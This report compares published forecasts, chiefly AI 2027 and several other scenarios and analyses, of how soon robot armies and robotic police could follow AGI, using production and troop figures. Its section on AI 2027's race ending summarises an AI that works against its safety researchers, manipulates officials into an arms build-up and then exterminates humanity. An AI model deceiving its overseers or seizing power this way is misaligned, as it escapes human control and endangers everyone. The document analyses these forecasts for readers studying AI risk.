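# How Long After AGI Could Robot Armies or Robotic Police Exist? The Published Estimates

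## What the estimates measure

A robot army is an armed force in which machines do most of the work that soldiers do now. Robotic police are machines that patrol, detain and disperse people inside a country in place of human officers. No country has either. Over the past few years, AI forecasters and researchers have estimated how soon both could follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Their estimates range from little more than a year to a decade or more.

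Rulers have always needed people to fight for them and keep order. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that this need has helped keep governments accountable, and that a government whose machines did the soldiering and produced the revenue could ignore its citizens much as some oil-funded rulers do. He also expects a state with automated industry to outproduce any rival in weapons. Both effects depend on when the machines arrive in large numbers. If that happens fifteen years after AGI rather than two, countries will have far more time to write laws or prepare defences.

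In this report, the *lag* is the time from AGI to a named level of robot production or deployment. Some authors count from superintelligence instead, which is AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Authors also choose different endpoints, so two who expect robot production and deployment to unfold identically can still publish different numbers.

### Where the lag starts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company builds superhuman AI, and special industrial zones make a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. At least four moments in the story could serve as the start of the lag.

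| Moment in the scenario | Date | Months to the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: AI does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 21 |
| The company announces AGI | July 2027 | 17 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all cognitive work in AI research | August 2027 | 16 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 12 |

So the lag for the same robots is one year or nearly two, depending on the starting milestone. None of the four rows quite matches AGI as defined above. The July announcement is a company's claim that its own system is better than its typical employee, and the December milestone goes well past what AGI requires. AI that does human cognitive work at a competitive cost probably falls between these two, which would make the lag 12 to 17 months.

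The choice of starting point changes the lag by only months because so much happens in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that year's progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. At the slowest pace, the five months between the AGI announcement and superintelligence would become 25. If the robots still took a year after that, the lag would be one year counted from superintelligence, but a little over three years counted from the announcement.

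Binder starts at AGI and assumes that neither superintelligence nor any new technology follows. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the institute labels a rough research note, includes a growth calculation that starts when AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Binder and Forethought disagree about how long after AGI that would happen. Binder thinks the step is small, because an AI that could do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Forethought expects AI to master physical tasks after cognitive ones, partly because data about physical work is expensive to gather. If Forethought is right, a lag measured from robot control leaves out the time between AGI and robot control.

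### Where the lag ends

The phrase "robot army" combines three separate steps: designing machines that can do the job, building enough of them, and getting an institution to deploy them.

On design, Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. The machines lacked a cheap controller that could see and think. This is good evidence about factory work but weaker evidence about soldiering, where a machine must also cross broken ground, keep working when an enemy jams its signals, and tell a fighter from a bystander.

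Building enough machines takes time even after the design is finished. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies of it at once, but Forethought expects that building a million copies of a perfect humanoid robot would take years.

Fielding means that an army or police force buys the machines, maintains them, writes rules for them and trusts them enough to replace people with them. Even in *AI 2027*, a fast scenario, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the Pentagon's early use of AI, and commanders agree to take humans out of the loop only once they believe that China is building terrifying weapons. The steps overlap, since an army can field a few hundred early models while engineers are still improving the design, so adding the three durations would overstate the lag. But finishing one step early does not help much if another is years behind.

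The published end points mark different stages of this path. A million robots a month is a production rate for robots of every kind, not a count of robot soldiers. In *AI 2027*, most new industrial capacity goes into building more industrial capacity and only part goes into weapons. Its swarms of new military drones appear in 2029. Binder expects robot production to grow from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years of AGI, but this isn't a count of soldiers either, since most of his robots are factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and wheeled manipulators.

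Writers on coups tend to use the *fully automated military* as their end point, meaning a force that can operate without the cooperation of human soldiers. This is a stricter standard than a robot army, because a force could be nine-tenths machines and still stop working if its mechanics walked out. People who fear coups care about whether humans can still refuse in this way.

### How many soldiers and police there are to replace

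Congress authorised an active-duty force of 1,302,800 for 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a briefing on the annual defence bill. That total excludes the Coast Guard and is a legal target, so the actual headcount can differ. USAFacts' *How many troops are in the US military?* gives 1.35 million active-duty troops in March 2026. The Pentagon has asked for 40,100 more people in the 2027 budget year. The Army's share of the increase is concentrated in areas such as air defence, artillery, cyber and defence against drones, so drones are currently adding to the demand for American soldiers in at least one area.

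The United States also had 751,989 full-time sworn police officers in 2025, not counting civilian staff, according to the FBI's *Officers Killed and Assaulted in the Line of Duty, 2025* (2026). They work for thousands of separate employers. The FBI's assault figures for 2025 came from 12,144 agencies.

China's government put its active force at 2 million in a 2019 defence white paper, China Daily reported. *Back to the Basics* (Mei and Blasko, 2024) cites two other figures: an estimate of 2,035,000 from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, and 2.185 million from the Pentagon. Mei and Blasko suspect that the Pentagon figure may include uniformed civilians who are not on active duty. The institute also estimates that the People's Armed Police has 500,000 members. This paramilitary force mainly helps the civilian police with domestic security, and its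 secondary mission is to assist the army in external defence. Machines that took over its work would usually count as robotic police, but would be part of a robot army during a war. None of these figures include China's ordinary civilian police.

Smaller states need far fewer machines. The United Kingdom had 182,980 service personnel on 1 July 2026, including 127,060 full-time trained personnel, according to the government's *Quarterly service personnel statistics* (2026).

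At a million robots a month, factories would match the size of the American active-duty force in about forty days and the British one in less than a week. At 100,000 robots a year, matching the American force would take thirteen years. Most of the disagreement about production lies between those two rates.

One machine per person is only a rough ratio, however. Forethought estimates that a robot under AI control could do the work of six average manual labourers, because it works day and night (a factor of three) and as well as the most productive people (a factor of two). At that ratio, about 217,000 machines would do the work of the American active force, but the ratio may well not hold for soldiers. An army at war has to replace the machines it loses, and a police force has to be in many places at once, however hard each officer works. On the other hand, many people in uniform do staff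 work, teaching or research, which software may be able to do without a robot body. A few hundred thousand to a few million machines seems a reasonable range for a large state, with the low end more plausible in peacetime.

### Doubling time

Most of the calculations use a *doubling time*, the time a growing quantity takes to double. Suppose a country starts with 20,000 suitable robots and the stock doubles every year. It has 40,000 after one year, 160,000 after three and 1.28 million after six, about the size of the active-duty US military. If the stock doubled every six months, it would reach that size in three years. It would also take three years if the country started with 160,000 robots and the stock still doubled every year. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start over a rival means four times the production.

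Doubling yearly robot production does not double the total number of robots. If a country has a million robots, then makes 50,000 more in one year and 100,000 the next, its yearly production has doubled, but its stock has grown by less than a tenth in the second year.

Forethought's doubling time is for the world's stock of robots. That stock most recently took six years to double, and Forethought tentatively expects it to double in about a year once AI can run the machines. Binder's doubling time, also roughly a year, is for the physical output of an economy that has already automated everything. He expects the existing economy to take several years after AGI to double its total production for the first time, because it starts with few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Applying his one-year figure from the first day of AGI would therefore give a date that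 is too early.

### Calendar dates, and three kinds of estimate

If AGI arrives later, a robot army arrives later too, but the lag between them need not change. With a four-year lag, AGI in 2030 puts the robot army in 2034, and AGI in 2050 puts it in 2054. We therefore learn less about the lag from news about AI timelines, in either direction, than it seems. Kokotajlo and colleagues have added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published it, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Someone who moves their AGI date three years later can keep the same intervals between AGI and the events that follow it.

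A long delay in AGI's arrival could shorten the lag between AGI and robot armies or police, since ordinary industry would keep making robots in the meantime. If the world's robot stock kept doubling every six years, as it did most recently, twenty extra years would multiply it about tenfold. If the stock then began doubling every year, the larger starting stock would shorten the lag by a little over three years.

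Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption are negligible next to this uncertainty. That is fair when estimating the calendar date, but not when estimating the lag after AGI. If factories need three years and armies need another three to adopt what the factories make, adoption doubles the lag.

The estimates also differ in kind. *AI 2027* is a scenario, one dated sequence of events that Kokotajlo and colleagues chose as their best guess while calling it one of many possible futures. A scenario is useful for checking whether a sequence of events is coherent, but it doesn't give the probability of the whole sequence, which must be lower than that of its least likely step. Binder and Forethought give conditional estimates of about how fast production would grow if AI reached a given level of capability. Someone who thinks AGI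 is fifty years away could accept these estimates, because they don't depend on when it arrives.

An unconditional market forecast estimates how many robots companies will sell by some year, accounting for the possibility that AGI does not arrive in time to matter. An analyst might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and expect the world to have 10 million humanoid robots in 2035 if it does and 500,000 if it doesn't. Her median forecast for 2035 would be 500,000, and her average would be 2.4 million. A reader who compared her median with a conditional estimate of 10 million would wrongly conclude that she rejects fast growth after AGI.

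## AI 2027: a million robots a month by the end of 2028

*AI 2027* has two endings, which split in October 2027. Safety researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain find signs that its newest AI is working against them, and a committee of managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. In the slowdown ending, the company returns to an older, weaker model that people can monitor, and rebuilds from there. Both endings include a very fast build-up of robots, but on different dates.

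### The race ending

In AI 2027, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027 and has superintelligence by December. Its AI, Agent-5, spends the next six months advising senior officials and winning their trust, and there is no large robot build-up in that time. Sometime after mid-2028, Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building dangerous new weapons, and promises that within a few months they will have weapons that can resist anything China makes. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing.

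Both governments then create special economic zones, where AI plans production and officials waive the usual red tape. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI come to build the factories, and Agent-5 instructs them through phones and glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month.

The industrial build-up takes only part of the 17 months since the AGI announcement. If the zones open after mid-2028, as the order of the story suggests, their output rises from zero to a million robots a month in about half a year. The million may also be the combined output of both countries, which would let each army draw on only about half.

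In 2029 both powers are "bristling with new weapons", including insect-sized drones that poison infantry, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, long-range missiles and interceptors. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland add undersea drones that would follow enemy nuclear submarines, and suggest that a few thousand might be enough. Weapons like these could decide a war, but they can't hold a town or guard a supply depot. So the 2029 date is for a new arsenal, and a force in which machines do most of the work of soldiers could come later.

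The production figures allow a rough estimate of how much later. If output rises steadily from zero to a million a month over the second half of 2028, then doubles every year, the zones would make about 3 million robots by the end of 2028 and another 17 million in 2029. If one robot in ten went to the armed forces, the two countries would have as many military robots as they now have active-duty troops (about 3.3 million) by mid-2030, three years after the AGI announcement. If one in five did, the countries would reach that number in late 2029. These shares are illustrative, since *AI 2027* gives no figure for how many robots the military receives.

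Agent-5's successor never needs such an army. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, and drones only hunt down the survivors.

### The slowdown ending has robots sooner

In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives four months later than in the race ending, but the robots arrive about six months earlier. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and both countries announce their special economic zones.

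In this ending, OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, starts buying car plants and converting them to make robots. American plants make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that OpenBrain could pay for the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. Planners expect production to reach a million robots a month by mid-year.

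The zones are running by May. Their robots match or exceed human dexterity in most kinds of movement, and the Pentagon has first claim on them. Most go to factories and construction sites, but many are drones and missiles. America now has what people call a robot army, though it is much smaller than human armies. In July the two countries agree to a treaty, and the arms build-up slows.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
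|---|---|---|
| AGI announced | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Special economic zones | Apparently after mid-2028 | Announced February 2028, running by May |
| New robotic weapons in quantity | 2029 | May 2028 |
| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | Mid-2028 (projected) |
| Lag from the AGI announcement | 17 months | About 11 months |
| Lag from superintelligence | 12 months | About 2 months |

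In this ending, the lag from superintelligence falls to two months because the zones open before superintelligence arrives. Human-expert-level AI is enough to start converting factories, so AGI is the more useful starting point for measuring the lag. The gap between the endings also suggests that the exact month deserves little weight.

Going from 100,000 robots a month to a million takes a little over three doublings. Even if the first 100,000 a month were available immediately, production would have to double about every five weeks between February and June. OpenBrain could instead convert nearly every car plant in the country, assuming each plant makes one robot for every car it used to make. A plant might make more than that, since a person-sized robot weighs perhaps a twenty-fifth as much as a two-ton car. But weight is a poor guide to how hard a humanoid is to build, because it contains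 many motors and sensors for its weight.

The million robots a month include self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids. Kokotajlo and Lifland say many of the new robots can't move around and are really new kinds of machine tools.

Neither ending of AI 2027 gives a date for robotic police that patrol streets and detain people. In the slowdown ending, the American government does have a superintelligent surveillance system by 2029, which it mostly uses against real crime, and drones assist a bloodless coup in China around 2030.

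### Converting factories five times faster than in the Second World War

During the Second World War, car makers switched to making planes and tanks. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a similar conversion about five times faster, with a million superintelligences in charge. They call this a reasonable guess that allows for bottlenecks, but say they are "very uncertain".

AI 2027 attributes the speed-up to AI management. An AI could be on a video call with every worker, explaining which piece to install and where, and on the phone to every supplier, tracking each part. As a real example of fast building, the report cites a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time. It takes the claim with "a massive grain of salt" and says it would otherwise project much faster growth.

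Better management would help with some delays, such as when crews wait for parts, suppliers send the wrong ones, or managers discover a problem weeks after it starts. But concrete still needs time to set, and a factory that needs a special grinding machine has to wait until someone makes it. The data centre is weak evidence that management can shorten these waits, because Musk's builders were mostly installing finished chips and servers, while a robot maker may need production equipment that doesn't exist yet.

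The estimate is very sensitive to the factor of five. If conversion went at wartime speed, getting from the opening of the zones to a million robots a month would take two and a half years rather than half a year, and the lag from the AGI announcement would be about three and a half years. If the preparation in the first half of 2028 also took five times as long, the lag would be nearly five and a half years.

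*How fast could robot production scale up*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, examines past surges in demand, such as wartime mobilisation and the boom in drones after the invasion of Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, these surges made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times faster. At that pace, production of four-legged robots would double every 5 to 8 months, and production of established types every 10 to 16 months. If AI management made that growth another five times faster, doubling would take one to three months, and a tenfold increase would take three to eleven months. So half a year is plausible if the factor of five is right, but that factor is a judgment about what superintelligence could do, and no past conversion can confirm it.

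### The car factory that makes its own weight

After conversion, growth depends on how quickly robots and factories can make more of themselves. In *AI 2027*, the zones would double in size in about a year if they had to make everything themselves. Trade with the rest of the economy shortens the doubling time. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this effect to be huge at first, when the zones are small and there is plenty of existing equipment to buy or strip for parts. They expect it to fade once the zones need more than the human economy can supply.

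AI 2027 also says that economic growth in its scenario speeds up about thirtyfold (1.5 orders of magnitude) over a few years. Today's world economy doubles about every twenty years, so it would then double every seven or eight months.

Growth at this pace is too slow to explain a million robots a month in 2028. Output takes more than three years to grow tenfold if it doubles every year, and about two years if it doubles every seven or eight months. So nearly all of the 2028 output has to come from converting existing plants, and self-reproducing industry matters mainly for 2029 and later.

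The evidence for the one-year figure is a short calculation about a car factory. The Empire State Building has 2.77 million square feet of floor space and weighs 365,000 tons. Tesla's Shanghai factory has 4.5 million square feet. At the same weight per square foot, it would weigh

(4.5 ÷ 2.77) × 365,000 ≈ 593,000 tons.

The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. That is about 2.5 times the factory's own weight, so it makes its own weight in cars in a little under five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a skyscraper probably weighs more per square foot than a factory, which would make the true time shorter. They claim only that a car factory makes roughly its own weight in less than a year, and that "perhaps" a fully robotic economy could do the same.

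The arithmetic is right, but the factory is the last stage of a long supply chain. Other companies mine the ore, make the steel and glass, and produce the chips, so a robot economy that copied only the assembly plant would have no parts to assemble. The whole chain could make its own weight within a year only if all the mines, mills and supplier plants that serve this factory weighed at most about 900,000 tons, one and a half times as much as the factory. If they weighed ten times as much as the factory, it would take more than four years. While the zones are small, they can postpone this problem by buying steel and chips.

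Cars also can't make other cars, so to double in size, the zones have to make presses, furnaces, machine tools and buildings. A ton of precision machinery usually takes more skilled work to make than a ton of family cars. But much of a factory's weight is concrete and structural steel, which are simpler to make than cars. We can't tell from weight alone which effect is larger.

There is also the delay between making equipment and getting any use from it. Epoch AI reports that a new factory can take as little as 6 to 9 months to build in China, though 10 to 12 months is more usual, and at least two years in most Western countries. The delay matters because equipment inside a half-built factory makes nothing. If it takes *L* years for new equipment to start producing, and nothing wears out, then doubling every year requires industry to make

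ln 2 × 2^*L* ≈ 0.69 × 2^*L*

times its own weight in new equipment each year. With a six-month delay, industry must make about its own weight. With a one-year delay the figure is 1.4 times, and with a two-year delay it is 2.8 times. The Shanghai factory makes 2.5 times its own weight, and that is before counting its suppliers. At normal Western building speeds, then, even the generous version of the calculation doesn't quite give a one-year doubling time. The zones would have to build much faster than that, which is one reason why the waived red tape matters so much.

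Kokotajlo and Lifland do not expect raw materials to run out. The zones would start with ore from human-run mines. By the time they needed more than those mines could supply, AI would have found new deposits and perhaps built robots to mine the seabed.

*AI 2027* also suggests that a doubling time of one year could prove far too slow. Plants and insects can double in weeks, and algae can double twice a day. This is reasonable evidence that nature allows fast self-reproduction, but it has little bearing on the first few years after AGI, when robots would still be built in converted car factories. *AI 2027* compares forecasting these growth rates with asking the inventors of the steam engine how quickly a modern car factory could make its own weight in cars, and when the first such factory would exist. It also cites Forethought's calculation and broadly agrees with it.

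### What the critics doubt

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario for general readers, describes the sceptics' case in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics expect limited computing power to slow AI research, and regulations and the time needed to build factories to slow automation. If both obstacles are serious, the process takes decades, as AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, including the chip factories, and uses the extra chips to improve again.

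In the scenario, smarter researchers overcome limits on computing power by using computers more efficiently. Alexander says that about half of the progress since 2020 came from better algorithms. This is a good reason to think AI could improve quickly without new factories, but it doesn't make factories any faster to build. For faster factory construction, the scenario relies on the special economic zones and the factor of five.

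Someone could accept Alexander's argument about computing power and still agree with the sceptics about factories. They would expect AGI to become superintelligence quickly, but large numbers of robots to take years longer. Rapid progress in software could lengthen the lag between AGI and large numbers of robots, because the robot industry would have less time to grow before AGI arrived.

A contributor to *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks a lot depends on whether robots can make robots. Suppose 500 humanoids work in machine shops and factories as people do. They can sustain themselves only if they make more than 500 robots, plus the factory and machines, before they wear out. To double every year, they would have to make about ten robots a week, along with all the equipment those robots need.

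Whether the robots can reproduce themselves is a useful test for 2029 and later. The 2028 build-up could happen even if they can't, because human workers do much of the construction. If they still couldn't after that, output would depend on how many people and existing plants the government could redirect, and growth would slow as it ran out of both. That might still be enough for an army of a few million machines, but not for the robot economy AI 2027 describes.

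### How the forecasts have changed

Kokotajlo and his co-authors are much more confident in the early parts of the scenario than in the later ones. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up its own development in the scenario, and the trends become harder to predict. Once the scenario splits into separate endings, they compare forecasting to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. The robots come after that split, so they depend on the least certain parts of the scenario.

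The AI 2027 team has revised its dates for AI several times. In July 2025 it moved its median for the superhuman coder (an AI that can do the best human coder's job) a year and a half later. Its new forecast in early 2026 put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

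A few months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. They count coding as automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier. They define AGI as AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than the definition used here.

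The main reason was faster progress in coding. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, and now thought it was every 4. He had also expected automated coding to require AI that could complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but lowered this to one-year tasks after seeing what a new model could do.

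In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* describes it as a call for an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, so that its development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, explain that the plan is a proposal, not a prediction. The year 2040 is therefore a target rather than his forecast of when superintelligence will arrive if governments do not act.

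These revisions are about when AI will reach certain abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not appear to have published a new estimate of how long robots would take to follow. The closest they have come is grading the scenario's early predictions. Kokotajlo says events have moved about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and that automated coding would arrive in 2028 if that pace continued.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 17 months between the AGI announcement and a million robots a month would become 26, and the date would move from the end of 2028 to about the start of 2031. But the grading covers predictions for 2025, years before the scenario's robot build-up begins. AI research could run at 65% of the scenario's speed while factory conversion ran at 20%, which would match wartime conversion.

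## Situational Awareness and other dated scenarios

Many of the ideas in *AI 2027* had appeared a year earlier in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Aschenbrenner (2024), who had recently been fired from OpenAI. The essays give fairly precise dates for AGI and superintelligence, but only an order of events and rough timing for robots and robot armies.

Aschenbrenner gets his AGI date by extending past trends. In the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, AI went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-school student's. The abstract of *Situational Awareness* (2024), on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's event page for his talk, attributes this to computing power that grew about threefold a year, algorithms that became more efficient at the same rate, and chatbots that began turning into agents that carry out tasks. The first two multiply to about tenfold a year. Aschenbrenner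 finds it "strikingly plausible" that another jump of the same size will bring AGI by 2027. Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then automate AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into one year, which would put superintelligence in about 2028.

Superintelligence would then solve robotics. *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, a digest of the essays, lists the next consequences as explosive industrial growth, an overwhelming military advantage, and AI capable of overthrowing major governments. The military advantage includes drones and robot armies. Aschenbrenner says robots might delay things for a few years at most. He expects factories to move from human managers to AI directing human workers, and then to robots. He gives no dates or numbers of machines for any of this. His industrial figures are mostly about computing, with many trillions of dollars going into chips,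 data centres and power before the end of the decade.

Aschenbrenner expects a short delay because he thinks robotics is now mostly a problem of machine-learning algorithms. If robot bodies are good enough and only the controller is missing, hundreds of millions of AI researchers could develop it quickly. But a better controller doesn't increase the number of bodies, so a country with few robot factories would still have to build more factories.

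The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he also had money at stake. His financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Three later scenarios

Later writers have given dates for the robots. *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (L Rudolf L, 2025) describes fifteen years of AI, business and politics in deliberately specific detail. romeo, who had worked on *AI 2027*, wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) over three Sundays. It splits in 2033 into a fast branch, which America wins, and a slow one, which China wins.

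The third is *Android Dreams* (2025), a twenty-year forecast by someone who had built AI for robots at Tesla and the robotics company Dyna. Its starting milestone is "embodied general intelligence", roughly AI that can handle physical tasks in general. The announcement, reposted in *AI for Robots Future Predictions*, puts that milestone at 2031 and predicts more robots than humans by 2045.

| | L Rudolf L | romeo | *Android Dreams* |
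|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Declared in 2027 | 2033 (fast branch), or late 2034 to mid-2035 (slow branch) | Embodied general intelligence by 2031 |
| Mass robotics | 40 million humanoids shipped in 2033 | China making 100 million robots a year in early 2032 | More robots than humans by 2045 |
| Lag to mass robotics | 6 years | Minus 1 to minus 3 years | 14 years, from embodied general intelligence |
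| Military or police use | Millions of American robot soldiers by 2034; police drones by the mid-2030s | War fought largely with robots and drones in 2035 (slow branch) | Rivalry with China as a motive for building robots |
| What sets the pace | Data from the physical world, then energy, land and regulation | Training data until 2028, then manufacturing cost | AI for robot control |

The date of AGI in L Rudolf L's scenario is open to interpretation. OpenAI's chief executive declares AGI in 2027, and Anthropic privately believes it has AGI too. But around 2030 the best AI is only about as good as people at long projects with no clear measure of success, and humans still choose the strategy at companies and in governments. If AGI by this report's definition arrives only in 2030, the lag to production of 40 million humanoids a year is three years.

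In romeo's scenario, the first milestone is the superhuman coder, in January 2033. Superintelligence follows that summer in the fast branch and in June 2035 in the slow one. AGI falls between these two milestones, so mass robotics comes before AGI and the lag is negative.

### The robots arrive at about the same time

The lags in the first two columns differ far more than the robot forecasts behind them. In L Rudolf L's scenario, OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household humanoids in 2029, each for the price of a cheap car. In romeo's scenario, San Francisco has about 10,000 household robots in late 2029, and China has ten times as many. Both scenarios reach tens of millions of robots a year by 2032 or 2033. Most of the difference in lag comes from the predicted AGI dates, which are about six years apart.

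In both scenarios, robot makers gather data, cut costs and expand without waiting for AGI, though AI helps them. L Rudolf L estimates that AI roughly doubles the pace of robotics progress in the late 2020s. *AI 2027* assumes a much larger, fivefold speed-up for converting factories, but that comes from superintelligence.

On such a schedule, the lag is much shorter if AGI arrives later. There would be a few thousand clumsy humanoids in 2027, but there might be hundreds of millions of working robots in 2035.

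However, the schedule is very fast. In L Rudolf L's scenario, robot production capacity grows about fourfold a year, doubling every six months. OpenAI's output grows a little faster at first, from 15,000 robots in 2029 to a rate of a million a year in late 2031. This pace has some support for a new product, since Epoch AI's study of past surges suggested that production of four-legged robots could double every five to eight months. Keeping it up for four years would be harder, because each year's increase has to come from a much larger supply chain.

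At this growth rate, an industry that starts with ten times the output reaches any given level only about twenty months earlier.

In romeo's scenario, China's stock of industrial robots grows from 2 million in 2024 to 200 million in early 2032, doubling about every 13 months. Forethought expects a similar pace once AI can run the machines. But in romeo's scenario, AI doesn't learn to control robots well until 2028. If the stock kept doubling every six years until then, as it has recently, it would have to double every six or seven months afterwards to reach 200 million on time.

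In his scenario, the price of a robot also falls from about $20,000 to $2,000, even though the later machines can do much more. Buying 200 million robots would cost $4 trillion at the first price and $400 billion at the second, so the scenario depends on the price cut as well as the factories. The United States has 40 million robots, which still cost $10,000 each. He has since said the gap between the countries could be anywhere from fourfold to tenfold.

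*Android Dreams* starts from a similar date but moves more slowly. It predicts that by 2045 there will be as many robots as people, and that AI-controlled robots will make up half the world's GDP. The world will probably have more than nine billion people by then. Growing from China's 2 million robots in 2024 to nine billion would require the stock to double about every 21 months, or more slowly if the starting count included other countries' robots. An army would need far fewer robots. On the same growth curve, the world would have 90 million about twelve years before it had nine billion, so a country could probably have enough for an army in the early 2030s.

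### Robot soldiers and police drones

L Rudolf L's scenario gives the clearest date for an army. By 2034, seven years after AGI is announced, the American military can field hundreds of millions of small drones and millions of robot soldiers. By then, fast manufacturing has also produced a working missile shield, which AI designed around 2030.

Factories could have supplied a robot army earlier. If shipments quadrupled from 2032 to 2033, makers shipped about 10 million humanoids in 2032, nearly eight for every active-duty member of the US military. The household models would have been poor soldiers, and the United States would not have received all of them, so a delay of a year or two is believable. But the scenario doesn't describe what the Pentagon does in that time, and the estimate would be earlier if it bought robots sooner and later if it took longer to trust them.

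China's leaders have a different motive. In the early 2030s they are trying to hand most of the military over to AI so that the Party can keep control even if its human forces become unreliable. A government with this motive may accept worse performance in exchange for loyalty, and so may deploy the machines sooner than one that wants to win a war abroad.

The police in L Rudolf L's scenario are mostly drones and cameras. By the mid-2030s, police drones watch people almost everywhere outside the poorest countries, and ambitious young men who turn to crime move to places that can't afford the drones. This surveillance can find a person, but someone still has to make the arrest, and the scenario gives no date for machines taking over arrests.

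In the scenario, rulers of poorer countries buy cheap military robots and drones from abroad and use them, along with AI surveillance, to remove the threat of rebellion or a coup. North Korea has a robot military even though it never led in AI or robotics. The lag for a small state therefore depends on when a large producer is willing to sell, and it could be short even if the state has no robot industry.

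The military build-up in romeo's story comes much sooner after AGI, because the robots already exist. In the slow branch, the United States uses smuggled drones and military robots to attack Chinese data centres in the first half of 2035. After China gets superintelligence in June, its leaders give the AI control of nearly a billion robots. The AI then expands industry so quickly that the number of robots and drones doubles every month, and builds air defences that can stop nuclear missiles. The United States surrenders before the end of the year.

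A monthly doubling time is hard to believe here. The robots would have to make a billion more robots in the first month, along with the mines, power supply and factories to make two billion in the next. After a year there would be about 4,000 times as many. Even in *AI 2027*, which is not a cautious scenario, the zones take about a year to double when they must make everything themselves. This growth isn't really necessary for the war, since one in every 500 of China's existing robots would already match its active-duty force in number. The robots would have to be able to fight, though, and most of the ones romeo describes do simple handling work in factories and on building sites.

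His story also mentions a "universal Chinese ASI police force" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It enforces rules against suffering and dangerous activities after people have spread to other galaxies, so it is of little use for estimating when robots might patrol a city.

### Algorithms or data

Aschenbrenner's estimate of a few years assumes that robotics is a problem clever researchers can solve. L Rudolf L thinks that better algorithms help, but that learning to move still takes a lot of data from real robots in varied places. Companies have to sell robots to homes, warehouses and factories before they can collect this data, and simulation is only a partial substitute. A superintelligence could analyse the data in minutes, but it would still have to wait for robots to collect more.

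The disagreement over whether algorithms or data are the obstacle leads to different estimates of the lag after AGI. If algorithms are the obstacle, AGI could remove it within months, however few robots there are. If data is, the wait depends on how many robots are already working when AGI arrives and how much AI can learn from each hour of their work. People learn to use new tools with very little practice, so AI could in principle learn from much less data than it needs now. In L Rudolf L's scenario, data efficiency improves throughout the 2030s, but not enough to make real-world practice unnecessary.

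In romeo's scenario, video models solve the data problem before AGI, in 2028, when they become good enough to generate realistic worlds for robots to train in. He now finds three other sources of data more plausible: simulations that AI helps to code and that don't rely on generated video, large numbers of people paid to wear cameras and sensors while they do physical tasks, and warehouses full of robots whose work other AIs grade. Companies could start on all three without AGI, so he can keep a similar timetable without the video idea.

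L Rudolf L expects that once control is solved, the main limits will be energy and land, mostly because of regulation. In *AI 2027*, governments remove many of the same limits by creating special zones. In both scenarios, a government that wanted robots badly enough could overcome the physical obstacles fairly quickly, so the two timetables differ partly because of different political forecasts.

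In the comments on *A History of the Future*, one reader objected that AI progress seems to slow down around 2030. L Rudolf L replied that it doesn't, but that AI research still sometimes needs expensive experiments, and that by then raw intelligence limits almost nothing else. A commenter answered that, even with bottlenecks, a robot economy comparable to grass would take only a year or two, whereas L Rudolf L seemed to keep doubling times near a year for decades.

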